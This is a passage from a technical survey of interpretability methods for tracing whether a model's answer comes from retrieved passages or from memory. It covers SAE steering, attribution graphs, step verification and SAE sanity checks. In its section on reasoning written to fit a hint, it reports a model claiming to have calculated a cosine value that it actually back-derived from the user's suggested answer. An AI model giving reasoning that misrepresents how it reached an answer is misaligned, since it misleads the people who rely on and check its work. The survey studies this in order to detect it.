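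Xin and colleagues also found features that made the model refuse to answer. They then changed one word of the prompt, so that the model had to write "NULL" instead of "Unknown" when the passage didn't help. They retested 11 features that had produced "Unknown" more than 90 per cent of the time. Those from layer 19 or earlier still worked fairly well, but those from later layers almost never worked.

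One question was what IRC stands for, and the model answered "Infrared Remote Control" from the passage. Steering a feature in layer 15 changed the answer to "NULL", as it should. Steering a feature in layer 29 produced "Unknown", and steering one in layer 31 produced "Unknown" repeatedly. These late features promote a particular word, and they had passed the first test only because it happened to be the word used to refuse.

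The logits show how this can happen. Few layers follow layer 29, so much of what steering adds there goes directly to the output. Suppose steering with a feature raises the logit of "Unknown" by 0.1, relative to that of the answer, for each unit of α. At α = 40, the increase is 4. If the answer's logit was 2 higher than that of "Unknown" before steering, it will be 2 lower afterward, regardless of how the model processed the passage.

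Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, study this problem for features in general. They distinguish input features, which respond to particular words in the text, from output features, which make particular words more likely when steered. Few features do both. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, most features in the first half of the layers were input features, and most in the last third were output features. One input feature in layer 8 is active on the word "primary". Steering it strongly made the model write "school" repeatedly, as if it had just read "primary".

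Selecting output features makes steering more effective. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, it raised the score of SAE steering at one layer of Gemma 2 9B from 0.29 to 0.55, although prompting the model scored 1.08. But the features that promote "Unknown" would presumably also count as good output features, so a feature that steers well isn't necessarily part of the decision to refuse.

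This explanation works less well for features that switch the source. Because 300 passages contain many different answers, a feature that makes the model give the passage's answer nearly every time can't do so by promoting one fixed word, as a refusal feature can with "Unknown". It must affect something more general, such as how strongly the model copies from its input. Xin and colleagues tested only refusals with the changed wording and with prompts of up to five passages. Success in the latter tests stayed at about 80 per cent or higher.

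### Fewer features, chosen by how they interact

SpARE may steer more than 50 features in a single layer. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* that many of these features have little effect or interfere with the steering. In two layers of Gemma 2 9B, steering some single features changed more answers than steering SpARE's whole set.

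Their method, KPI, starts with the ten passage features in each layer that have the highest mutual information with the source used. It steers each one separately and records which features in the same and later layers increase the most. This gives a network in which an arrow from one feature to another means steering the first strengthens the second. KPI gives priority to features with many incoming arrows, on the reasoning that many others work through them. It tests these one by one, finds the layer with the most effective one, and steers the selected features in that layer and the layers before it. The final set had eight features for Gemma 2 9B on Macnoise and between 10 and 15 in the other cases.

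Zhang and colleagues tested KPI only on questions where the model had answered from memory despite the altered passage, so the unsteered scores are close to zero by design. The table gives the percentage of answers that switched to the passage. STA is another method that steers many SAE features at once.

| Method | NQ-Swap, Llama 3 8B | NQ-Swap, Llama 3.1 8B | NQ-Swap, Gemma 2 9B | Macnoise, Llama 3 8B | Macnoise, Llama 3.1 8B | Macnoise, Gemma 2 9B |
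|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Examples in prompt | 22.8 | 16.0 | 13.7 | 9.8 | 15.5 | 7.5 |
| STA | 61.2 | 24.0 | 31.7 | 47.2 | 38.3 | 14.8 |
| SpARE | 68.8 | 48.8 | 69.5 | 55.7 | 54.3 | 43.0 |
| KPI | 72.8 | 50.7 | 79.3 | 63.8 | 58.5 | 75.8 |

Zhang and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 18 per cent over SpARE, or about 10 percentage points. More than half of this gain comes from the last column, where they think SpARE did badly because it steered the wrong layers. In the other five columns, KPI leads by 2 to 10 points. Examples in the prompt did much worse here than in SpARE's own tests, presumably because the model's answers to these questions are the hardest to change.

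KPI and SpARE differ more clearly in their side effects. On questions with no conflict, where the unsteered models followed the passage at least 99 per cent of the time, accuracy was 95 to 99 per cent with KPI and 77 to 95 per cent with SpARE. KPI also reduced arithmetic performance less. Gemma's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems, fell from 62.6 to between 61 and 62 with KPI, and to between 53 and 55 with SpARE. KPI lowered Llama 3 8B's score more than Gemma's, from 38.2 to 33.0 with the NQ-Swap settings.

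The researchers also tried the same settings on FaithEval, which has longer made-up passages that support false answers. KPI raised the share of answers that followed the passage from around 50 per cent to between 58 and 61 per cent. SpARE lowered the share to between 11 and 22 per cent for the two Llama models. Settings tuned on swapped answers can therefore fail badly on other text, at least when they involve many features.

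All these successful switches towards the passage made a model repeat a false statement, because the datasets are built that way. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that the model should follow the retrieved evidence. That assumption would often be wrong for a hospital. GPT-4o rejected the altered olanzapine dose of 300 mg in ClashEval, but a method like KPI would push a model to repeat it. The features don't indicate which source is right, so somebody has to choose whether to switch the model towards the passage or towards its memory.

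### Whether the feature decided the source in an ordinary run

If steering a feature changes the source, one might conclude that the same feature determines the source when nobody intervenes. A researcher could then find out where an answer came from by checking whether the feature was active. The separation scores already give a reason for doubt. Suppose a feature is active in 55 per cent of passage answers and 20 per cent of memory answers. Its score of 0.35 is high enough for Xin and colleagues' tests, and steering it might work nearly every time. But the feature was inactive in 45 per cent of the passage answers, so it can't have produced those. In general:

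(1 − r_passage) + r_memory = 1 − s

The first term is the share of passage answers in which the feature is inactive, and the second is the share of memory answers in which it is active. With a score of 0.3, the two shares add up to 70 per cent. Combining several features or measuring how active they are would give better predictions. Still, a feature can steer the model almost perfectly even if it is a poor predictor of whether an ordinary answer comes from the passage or from memory.

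The list of features also depends on the sample. When Xin and colleagues drew their 500 examples again, the lists of features that scored above 0.3 in either direction shared only about 60 to 70 per cent of their combined entries.

#### Strengths that may never occur

Researchers tune α until steering works. Xin and colleagues searched between 1 and 80 for each feature's best value. Zhang and colleagues used multiples of each feature's largest recorded activation, adding 0.9 to 1.5 times that maximum per feature when they steered several together and 2 or 3 times when they steered one alone. Steering at these strengths may put the model in a state that no ordinary prompt produces, so its behaviour under steering is weak evidence about ordinary runs.

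SpARE limits how much it adds and removes to avoid excessive edits, but a large α can make the edit exceed those limits. In the earlier example, α = 1 leaves the passage feature at 0 and the memory feature at 3.0, both normal values. With α = 3, which Zhang and colleagues used when they ran SpARE on Gemma, the same edit would push the passage feature to −3.0, which no ordinary activation can reach, and the memory feature to 8.0.

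Random features are the usual check on whether any sufficiently large push could make the model use the passage. In Xin and colleagues' tests, they worked less well than selected features, which rules out that explanation. But about 88 per cent of the features in that dictionary have a separation score of exactly zero, and many of them are probably never active at the last token of such prompts. A stricter test would use features that are often active there, but equally often in both groups.

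#### Attention changes

Attention patterns provide the best evidence that steering uses the model's normal mechanism. Xin and colleagues identified four retrieval heads in Llama 3.1 8B. In unsteered runs, these heads attend strongly to the passage when the model answers from it, and more to the word "Unknown" in the instructions when it refuses or answers from memory. Steering towards the passage shifted their attention in the same way, while steering four random features made no significant difference. The steered features were in layers 1 to 15 and the heads in layers 16 to 26, so the change in attention came after the steering and before the answer.

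Zhang and colleagues saw something similar in Gemma, where their main feature, in layer 28, made most heads in a later layer attend more to the passage's answer. So steering appears to make the model read the passage much as it does when it uses the passage without steering. The trigger for this process in an unsteered run is still unknown, because many different features could affect the same heads.

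#### More than one route

Models often have several ways of doing the same thing, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that KPI doesn't rule out backup circuits. A feature that can switch the source may therefore be one of several, and a different one may have determined the source in a given run. The researchers also added the direction of their layer 28 feature in earlier layers, where it worked about as well. The effect seems to come from a direction that the model builds up over roughly layers 26 to 29, so naming one feature in one layer as the cause would be somewhat arbitrary.

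Removing features is a more direct test of whether the model needed them. Zhao and colleagues tried a version of SpARE that only removed features. The model then gave neither the passage's answer nor the one from memory, so accuracy was zero in both directions. If the passage features did nothing except select the passage, removing them should have made the model fall back on its memory. Zhao and colleagues take the result as a sign that SpARE removes what drives the original behaviour. It could equally mean that the features have other functions that the model needs to answer at all.

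SpARE also did worse than no steering when it only added features. But Zhang and colleagues, using a smaller set of features, found that adding alone worked well and that removal was less effective in early trials. Because these results are mixed, neither study establishes that its features were necessary for the original answer.

#### Suppressing copying in general

In conflict datasets, a model that copies less will seem to use its memory more. The attention heads that Campregher and colleagues studied seem to favour learned facts by reducing copying. When they multiplied the attention of such heads in GPT-2 by 5 or 10, the model gave more correct facts, but larger factors produced more answers that matched neither the fact nor the prompt. The effect also depended on the subject area, more so in the larger of their two models.

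SAE features that steer towards memory could also work by suppressing copying rather than by selecting the better-known fact. One could check by steering them when the passage agrees with the model's memory. If the right answer becomes less likely, the features are suppressing copying. The dependence on subject area also means that features found with trivia questions should be retested on drug doses before anyone uses them there.

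#### Short answers

The answers in these experiments are mostly names, dates or short phrases, and Zhang and colleagues kept their inputs to 256 tokens. A real assistant may write several paragraphs and use a different source for each sentence. Features at the last prompt token can at best show what the model was about to do when it began its answer. The tests also treat "the passage" as a single source. In the dosing case, steering towards the passages would not show whether the patient's record had any influence, because only the guideline contains a dose to copy.

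### Finding the direction without a dictionary

An SAE isn't necessary for this kind of steering. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, obtained a direction by subtracting averages. They generated pairs of sentences that contain the same wrong answer. For a question about which continent Elkhorn Ridge is on (Antarctica), one sentence places the ridge in the Americas. The other says that the Americas are a popular source of heirloom seeds. Models tend to copy from the first kind of sentence and to rely on memory with the second. With 7,642 data points covering 27 kinds of fact, the researchers calculated:

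v = average activation with irrelevant sentences − average activation with relevant sentences

Adding v should make the model answer from memory, and subtracting it should make the model copy from the passage. In Gemma 2 2B, adding 30v at the wrong answer's tokens in the passage raised the share of correctly recalled answers from near zero to 66 per cent on PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure entities. Subtracting 3v made the model copy the wrong answer from a vague sentence in 34 per cent of cases. In a smaller model, OLMo 2 1B, the corresponding shares were only 25 and 15 per cent.

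The claim in the paper's subtitle, that copying is easier to induce than recall, refers to how strongly the researchers had to intervene. Inducing copying took a tenth of the strength, hardly affected fluency, and worked from any of the three positions they tried. Inducing recall worked only at the wrong answer's tokens and made the text noticeably less fluent. The percentages don't contradict the claim, because the two tests used different kinds of sentence and their results aren't comparable.

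Adding v at the last token of the prompt, where the SAE studies intervene, reduced copying but didn't bring back the remembered answer. Farahani and colleagues conclude that the model has already accepted the passage by then. If so, features at the last token may carry the result of an earlier decision, made at the tokens of the passage. The last token can't be too late to restore remembered answers in every model, though, since SpARE steers there and raised their share on NQ-Swap from around 25 per cent to around 45. Running both methods on the same model and questions, at each position, would help settle this.

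Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, compared SpARE directly with a plain difference of averages on a knowledge-conflict task:

| Model | Unsteered | Difference of averages | SpARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 41.1% | 60.3% | 59.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 38.1% | 63.6% | 69.7% |

The SAE helped with Llama but made no real difference with Gemma. Liu and colleagues also questioned how such methods rank features. They kept the top 50 of 100 selected features and replaced the rest with random picks from ranks 51 to 150. Some of the 32 resulting sets steered better than the original 100. They suggest that an SAE often splits one concept into several similar features, only some of which rank highly.

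For tracing, the advantage of an SAE over a plain difference of two averages should be that a person can check what its features mean. These steering studies make little use of that advantage. They identify features by layer and number, and Zhang and colleagues count it as a strength that steering doesn't require describing the features in words. A direction that reliably switches the source is useful for controlling a model, but unless its parts have tested descriptions, it explains an answer no better than the difference of averages does.

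## Circuit case studies: tracing intermediate reasoning steps

Steering can switch a model between relying on the passage and relying on its memory, but it doesn't show how the model got from the passage to its answer. In the dosing case, the missing step is the conclusion that the patient has reduced kidney function. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to look for such steps in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

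"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" estimates that its attribution graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and its published examples come from these successes. The paper calls the examples existence proofs because each shows that a mechanism operates in a particular prompt, but not how common the mechanism is. The prompts contain no retrieved documents, though several require the model to combine facts as a RAG assistant would have to.

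### From Dallas to Austin

The simplest example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised the whole completion.

In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate features that promote the name of some capital. Together these promote "Austin". The "Dallas" features also connect directly to "Austin", so a shortcut that skips Texas operates alongside the two-step route.

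The researchers then changed the features in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" ones but hardly affected those that promote a capital, and the model named other state capitals. The researchers also ran the same question about Oakland and noted which features represented California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and added the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is a more specific test because few kinds of damage would make the model name the substituted state's capital, while many could stop it from saying "Austin". For some replacements that weren't US states, they had to add the features more strongly.

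Birardi and Paulo repeated the swap on all pairs of states in Gemma 2 2B and succeeded 72.8 per cent of the time. They also compared their automatic feature groups with a person's groups for the Dallas graph by trying to change the answer for each of the other 49 states to "Austin". The automatic groups succeeded for 40 states and the person's for 38. Random features never succeeded, and the most influential features in the graph succeeded for at most 6. However, in three of their four subject areas, random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled features did, so suppressing the original answer is poor evidence that a researcher has found the right step.

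Birardi and Paulo obtained the 72.8 per cent by counting the best combination of features for the city, the state and the capital, so it also does not measure the share of answers that depend on an intermediate step. If the swap includes features for "Austin", a new answer is not evidence that the model used "Texas" as an intermediate step. Testing that step requires changing only the state features.

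### A diagnosis that the prompt doesn't name

The case closest to the dosing question concerns a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant. She has pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, a blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. The model has to name one other symptom a clinician should ask about, and its output is "visual disturbances". These are a sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that is not mentioned in the prompt.

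Lindsey and colleagues found that features for preeclampsia were active anyway. The pregnancy contributed most to activating these features, followed by the blood pressure, and the other findings contributed much less. The preeclampsia features then activated features for further symptoms, including the one in the answer. Features for disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts were active at the same time.

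When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's most likely answer became decreased appetite, a symptom of those gallbladder and bile duct disorders. This is good evidence that the model used an unstated diagnosis, because the new answer fits the other diagnosis in the graph. But it is a single case, and the researchers warn that it doesn't justify trusting a model's medical answers without an expert.

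Another of their medical graphs was much less clear. In it, a 45-year-old man has fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model suggests asking about chest pain. Swollen ankles and breathlessness fed into features for heart failure, as expected. But the features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart, received only weak input from the listed symptoms. The researchers could not tell whether the model was weighing the two diagnoses against each other or why it had considered acute coronary syndrome at all, although its written rationale gives a tidy list of reasons.

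### Why a model answers when it doesn't know

An assistant may also answer from memory when it doesn't know the answer. To study this, Lindsey and colleagues asked a model which sport Michael Batkin plays, and it replied that it couldn't find a record of him. Features that promote such refusals seem to be active by default in conversations with a user, and features for unfamiliar names make these features more active.

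When the model was asked the same question about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the refusal features, and it said "Basketball". Activating these "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt made the model name apparently random sports, including chess.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" uses "known answer" features to explain an error the model made without any intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Several of these features were weakly active during this response. Suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer, so it seems to have treated a familiar name as a known answer.

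A hospital assistant could make a similar mistake with a familiar drug whose reduced dose it never learned. The drug's name might suppress the refusal and lead the model to supply a plausible number. This is only a hypothesis, because the experiments didn't test how a retrieved passage affects the refusal features. The circuit is also incomplete. The interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activations, and activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse to answer about Jordan.

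### Reasoning written to fit a hint

Lindsey and colleagues also tested whether written reasoning matches the steps a model takes. In one prompt, a user asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5 and said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated this value. According to the graph, it got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5.

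Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for division by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When the user's suggested answer changed, the written reasoning consistently ended at the new answer. On a similar comparison prompt that required the square root of 64, the model always wrote 8, whatever the user suggested.

A number in a retrieved passage could act like the user's hint. If the guideline says 20 mg, an assistant might write a dose calculation that works backward from 20, supplying whatever intermediate value is needed to reach it. Anyone can check for this without access to the model's activations by changing the number in the passage and seeing whether the calculation changes with it. The graph also describes how the model fitted the intermediate value to the hint.

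The graph doesn't show why the model used the hint, because the researchers did not trace what determined its attention. They also chose an artificial prompt and had a clear idea of what they would find, whereas someone auditing an assistant usually wouldn't know in advance which sentence of its reasoning to suspect.

### Judging written steps from their graphs

One way around the need for a prior guess is to build a graph for every written step and train a classifier to recognise the graphs of bad steps. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tried this with Llama 3.1 8B. Their method, which they first published in October 2025, is called Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV). It works as follows:

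1. Replace every MLP layer with a transcoder and let the resulting model write out its reasoning.
2. Build an attribution graph for each step of the reasoning and prune it.
3. Reduce each graph to a list of numbers, such as how many features are active, how strong and influential they are, in which layers they occur, and how densely they connect.
4. Train a classifier to predict from these numbers whether the step is correct.

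The researchers used three sets of problems: true-or-false logic expressions, arithmetic expressions, and GSM8K's school-level word problems. A program could check the steps for the first two. For GSM8K, a larger Llama model labelled the steps, and the researchers reviewed a substantial part of the labels.

The table gives the AUC for detecting incorrect steps. The best competing method in each column uses only the model's output scores.

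| Trained on | Tested on logic | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Arithmetic | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| GSM8K | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| All three | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Best competing method | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

CRV did best on each task when its training data included that task. It transferred poorly between tasks, and the classifier trained on word problems was useless for logic. Zhao and colleagues conclude that different kinds of reasoning fail in different ways inside the model. An assistant's developer would therefore need labelled reasoning steps about drug doses, and probably a separate set about financial reports.

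Even with the better scores, CRV would raise many false alarms. To catch 95 per cent of incorrect steps, it would also flag 37 per cent of correct steps in arithmetic and 80 per cent in GSM8K. If 70 of 1,000 GSM8K steps were wrong, it would catch about 67 of them but also flag about 740 correct steps.

It is also unclear how much the graphs contribute. Zhao and colleagues describe the signal as a "structural fingerprint", but the measures of how the graph's nodes connect mattered least. Removing them lowered the arithmetic AUC only from 0.925 to 0.909, while removing the statistics on individual features lowered it to 0.883. The baselines included classifiers trained on the model's average activations, which scored about 0.54, but no classifier that used the transcoder features without a graph. Such a classifier would need much less computation and might do nearly as well.

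#### Correcting a step

The researchers also used CRV to find and repair an error. The model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied by 7 too early and ended with 105. CRV flagged the second step, whose graph contained a very active last-layer feature associated with multiplication. After the researchers set that feature to zero, the model added 7 to get 21 and then multiplied to get the right answer, 147. In another case, they corrected an error by strengthening a feature that was too weak.

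Two corrections can't show how often this would work. The multiplication case also has a simpler explanation. The faulty step began with the word "Multiply" and the corrected one with "Add". A last-layer feature acts almost directly on the output, so suppressing it may only have made "Multiply" less likely. The features that Xin and colleagues found for the word "Unknown" worked this way. If this feature did too, the repair doesn't explain why the model chose to multiply.

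Zhao and colleagues say CRV takes too much computation for routine use and present it as a research tool. It predicts only whether a step is correct, so it would also miss post-rationalisation.

### Whether single features represent reasoning

If some features were active only when a model reasons, one could monitor those features instead of building a graph for every step. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) looked for such features in DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a model trained to write long reasoning before it answers. They started with ten words, like "perhaps", "however" and "alternatively", that are much more common in such reasoning than in ordinary solutions.

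Their ReasonScore compares how active an SAE feature is near these words with how active it is elsewhere:

ReasonScore = (share of activity near the words) × H^0.7 − (share of activity elsewhere)

"Share" means the feature's average activation in that text divided by the total for all features. H measures how evenly the feature responds to the ten words. It is 0 if the feature responds to only one word and 1 if it responds to all ten equally. The score therefore excludes a feature that detects only "wait", but not one that detects all ten words and nothing else.

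The researchers examined the 200 highest-scoring features by hand and judged that 46 represented uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They steered each of the 46 on a set of 500 mathematics problems. Nine raised accuracy by at least half a percentage point, and the rest had little effect or lowered it. They then tested the best nine, and one that shortened the reasoning, on three benchmarks. These are some of the results:

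| Feature steered | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Tokens of reasoning on AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 93.2% | 50.0% | 12,400 |
| 61104 | 66.7% | 95.0% | 53.0% | 12,000 |
| 4395 | 56.7% | 95.4% | 52.0% | 14,700 |
| 16778 | 56.7% | 94.0% | 51.0% | 14,100 |
| 3942 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 46.5% | 11,100 |

The largest gain, on the AIME mathematics competition, is four more problems solved out of 30. The researchers also chose the features partly by their results on MATH-500, so the gains there are probably somewhat inflated, and the table has no comparison with random features. Feature 61104, however, raised accuracy while slightly shortening the reasoning, so longer reasoning can't explain its gain.

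#### The test with inserted words

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether such features respond to reasoning or just to the words that usually come with it. They compared texts containing written reasoning with ordinary web text and kept the 100 features that differed most between the two, in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Galichin and colleagues had trained one of the SAEs they tested.

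They then inserted a few of the words that most strongly activate each feature into web text that contained no reasoning. This noticeably activated 45 to 90 per cent of the features, including those with small effects, depending on the combination. In the 14 combinations in the main results, the effect was large for 23 to 66 per cent of the features.

For up to 20 of the remaining features in each of those combinations, Gemini 3 Pro guessed what the feature detected. As counterexamples, it wrote text without reasoning that should activate the feature and paraphrases that kept the reasoning but should leave the feature almost inactive. It had up to ten rounds for each feature. None of the 248 features passed, and Gemini's confidence was high for 236 of them. Many responded to phrases like "Let's break down" or "The problem asks".

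Ma and colleagues suggest that the sparsity penalty itself favours such cues. Suppose an activation contains a cue of strength 1, such as the word "wait", plus a part that represents the reasoning and varies from text to text. If the reasoning part has the same average squared length as the cue but spreads over 100 directions, its typical strength in each is only 0.1. An L1 penalty with λ = 0.4 lowers every feature activation by 0.2 and sets those below 0.2 to zero. This leaves the cue at 0.8, but the reasoning part keeps only about 1 per cent of its squared length. An SAE could thus have a clear feature for "wait" and almost nothing for the reasoning, even if the model represents both. Real SAE training is more complicated, and the researchers offer this example only as motivation for their tests.

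#### How far the two studies conflict

The disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest, because Ma and colleagues chose their candidates differently and did not set out to test the 46 hand-checked features. They also cut the texts into 64-token pieces, which may be too short for a feature that tracks a long argument. With ten rounds, Gemini might find counterexamples for almost any feature. Testing well-understood features with the same procedure would show how hard the procedure is to pass.

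Galichin and colleagues found one result that word detection alone doesn't explain well. They trained an SAE on the reasoning model's base model, then continued training it on different combinations of model and text. Only 4 per cent of the 46 features appeared when the base model read text full of the reasoning words, compared with 51 to 60 per cent when the reasoning model read such text. Features that only detected words should have appeared in both cases. This suggests that the features depend on something the model learned in its reasoning training, although that could still be a habit of using certain phrases.

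Steering doesn't settle whether a feature represents reasoning either. Ma and colleagues point out that strengthening a feature for "wait" can change how a model writes, and even its accuracy, without the feature representing any reasoning. In their small test on Gemma 3 12B, steering three features never raised accuracy. They call the changes minimal, but steering one of the features cut the GPQA score from 37.9 to 13.6 per cent. That is below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options, so the model may have stopped giving usable answers.

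For tracing, the objection matters more than whether the 46 features are genuine. A feature labelled "checks the source" or "compares the passages" could respond to phrases such as "according to the guideline". It would then be active whenever the assistant writes that phrase, even if it recalled the dose from memory. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features, and the reasoning may involve many features together.

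### What makes a model write "Wait"

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, used graphs to examine one of these words directly. They compared a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with a version trained to reason at length. A separate transcoder for each layer learned only what the extra training had changed:

base model's MLP output + transcoder output ≈ reasoning model's MLP output

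This difference is easier to describe than a whole MLP layer, so few features are active at once. A language model classified 8.6 per cent of a sample of these features as related to reasoning, and far more as related to mathematics, science and code, or to language in general.

On one competition problem, the model correctly concluded that the answer was 70 and then wrote "Wait", as if to check it. In the graph the researchers built for that word, the main contributions came from features that promote words like "Wait". Those features depended partly on features for the prompt's formatting. The answer "70" contributed almost nothing, and no feature in the graph represented doubt or checked the result.

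Removing 5,623 features of these two types reduced the word "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 uses per 1,000 tokens and made responses less than half as long. Accuracy stayed the same on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26 to 20 per cent on the fourth. Removing as many as 50,000 random features had smaller effects. Suppressing the selected features in the original reasoning model also shortened its answers, with a slightly larger loss of accuracy.

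The graph includes only features for what the extra training changed, so it would omit a check that the base model could already perform. Even so, the removal experiment suggests that much of the hesitation in this model had little to do with getting the answer right. When an assistant writes "Wait, let me check the guideline again", the guideline may not affect the answer that follows.

### Looking for the kidney step

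The preeclampsia case suggests how to look for the intermediate step in the dosing answer. The patient's record should give a laboratory value, such as an eGFR of 25, without saying kidney function is reduced. A feature for reduced kidney function would have to come from the model's interpretation of the number. The same record with an eGFR of 95 would supply the features for normal kidney function, as the Oakland prompt supplied those for California.

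It also helps to use a guideline with two dose limits and to change both to numbers the model couldn't have learned, say 34 mg for normal kidney function and 17 mg for reduced function. The researcher would build the graph for the dose and look for a path from the eGFR value through the kidney feature to "17". If the kidney feature only directs attention to the right line of the guideline, an ordinary graph won't show this path, and the researcher would also need to break down the attention scores as Kamath and colleagues did.

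The test is to replace "reduced kidney function" with "normal kidney function" inside the model while leaving the text alone:

| How the model gets the dose | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the guideline's rule to the kidney finding | 17 mg | 34 mg |
| Copies the 17 without using the kidney finding | 17 mg | 17 mg |
| Uses the kidney finding but recalls the limit from memory | 20 mg | 40 mg |

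In this test, the swap should leave out features that promote particular numbers, since changing those would change the answer however the model had reached it. Attention should be free to change, because the kidney finding may affect the answer through it. Random features from the same layers should be swapped as a control.

The position of the swap also matters. Lindsey and colleagues found that models often store information on line breaks and punctuation. When writing a rhyming poem, the model chose "rabbit" as a likely rhyme at the line break before the line, and steering that choice had an effect only at that position. The model might likewise store its conclusion about the kidneys at the end of the patient's record, so a swap at the last token of the prompt could miss it.

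If the answer changes to 34 mg, that is good evidence that the model used the kidney finding to reach its answer. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. The model may have copied the number, the researcher may have missed some of the kidney features, or a second route may have produced the answer, like the direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

### Several passages and assistants that search

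Real RAG prompts are much harder to trace than these examples. Birardi and Paulo report that a graph for one short factual sentence in Gemma 2 2B usually contains 600 to 5,000 features, and they tested only questions that need two facts. Mao and colleagues' study of saved facts is closer to RAG, but they did not trace attention.

These graphs hold attention fixed, which is the main obstacle when there are several passages. The assistant has to pick the relevant sentence from many similar ones, and a graph wouldn't show, for example, that it used passage 2 over passage 4 because passage 4 applied to children.

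When an assistant runs its own searches, a single graph can miss part of what led to the answer. The assistant might read the patient's record, write the query "dose limit in renal impairment", and then answer from the guideline that the search returns. A graph for the dose treats the query as ordinary input, so a path that reaches the word "renal" in the query stops there. Tracing that word back to the record requires another graph, for the moment when the model wrote it. The search engine then selects the guideline, and no graph of the language model covers that step. The final graph could therefore show no influence from the record, even if the record is the reason the guideline was retrieved.

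Sparser dictionaries may make longer texts easier to trace. The dictionaries Hu and colleagues used for their graph averaged 1.4 active features per layer, or about 39 per token over 28 layers, compared with about 235 for the Claude 3.5 Haiku transcoder. They could therefore trace a word that came after about 1,100 tokens of reasoning. A developer who has trained a model to answer from documents could use the same method to study what that training changed. But the features would leave out whatever the base model already did, including most of its parametric memory.

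## Control experiments: do the features beat random and simple baselines?

Every trace in the case studies relies on the labels of its features. A readable label, such as "reduced kidney function" in a graph for the dosing answer, does not guarantee that the model represents the concept, that the feature is active whenever the concept is present, or that the answer depended on it. Readers will naturally assume all three. Researchers have tested these assumptions with control experiments, mostly on SAEs and rarely on transcoders.

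Part of the problem is that most labels describe when a feature is active but not what it does. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) calculated from the weights how features affect the next attention layer. A feature can change what an attention head searches for, or how much attention a token receives, without resembling any particular word. A feature that directs the assistant to the right line of the guideline could work like this, and its top snippets might suggest only a vague label such as "clinical text".

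### SAEs trained on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced their weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread, and trained SAEs on the resulting models. Llama 3.1 70B then labeled 100 features per SAE and used each label to judge where the feature was active.

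For the largest model, the labels worked about as well on the random networks as on the trained one, but the gap was wider for the smallest models. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector for every token, so the same word had a different vector each time it appeared. The labels then did little better than chance.

Random networks can produce readable features because text already has structure. If a network turns the word "renal" into a similar vector each time, an SAE can learn a "renal" feature even though the network's weights are random. At every depth of the random networks, most features responded to only one or a few different tokens, whereas features in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude that a high average label score can't show that an SAE has found something the model learned,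 not that SAEs find nothing in trained models.

In the dosing case, a "kidney" feature that is active on the word "renal" in passage 1 may show only that the word is present. A researcher could test the feature on records that give only an eGFR value, and could also repeat the search on a randomised copy of the model to see whether a similar feature appears.

### Dictionaries with random directions

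Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised the dictionary instead. They first tested whether SAEs can recover known features. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 directions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four kinds of SAE with the correct number of features and the correct sparsity.

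All four SAEs explained about 71 per cent of the variance in the activations when some directions were much more common than others, as in real text. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, and the fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the recovered directions were common ones. A dictionary might therefore have no feature for a rare disease or an unusual contract clause, and a trace would leave that concept out even if the model used it.

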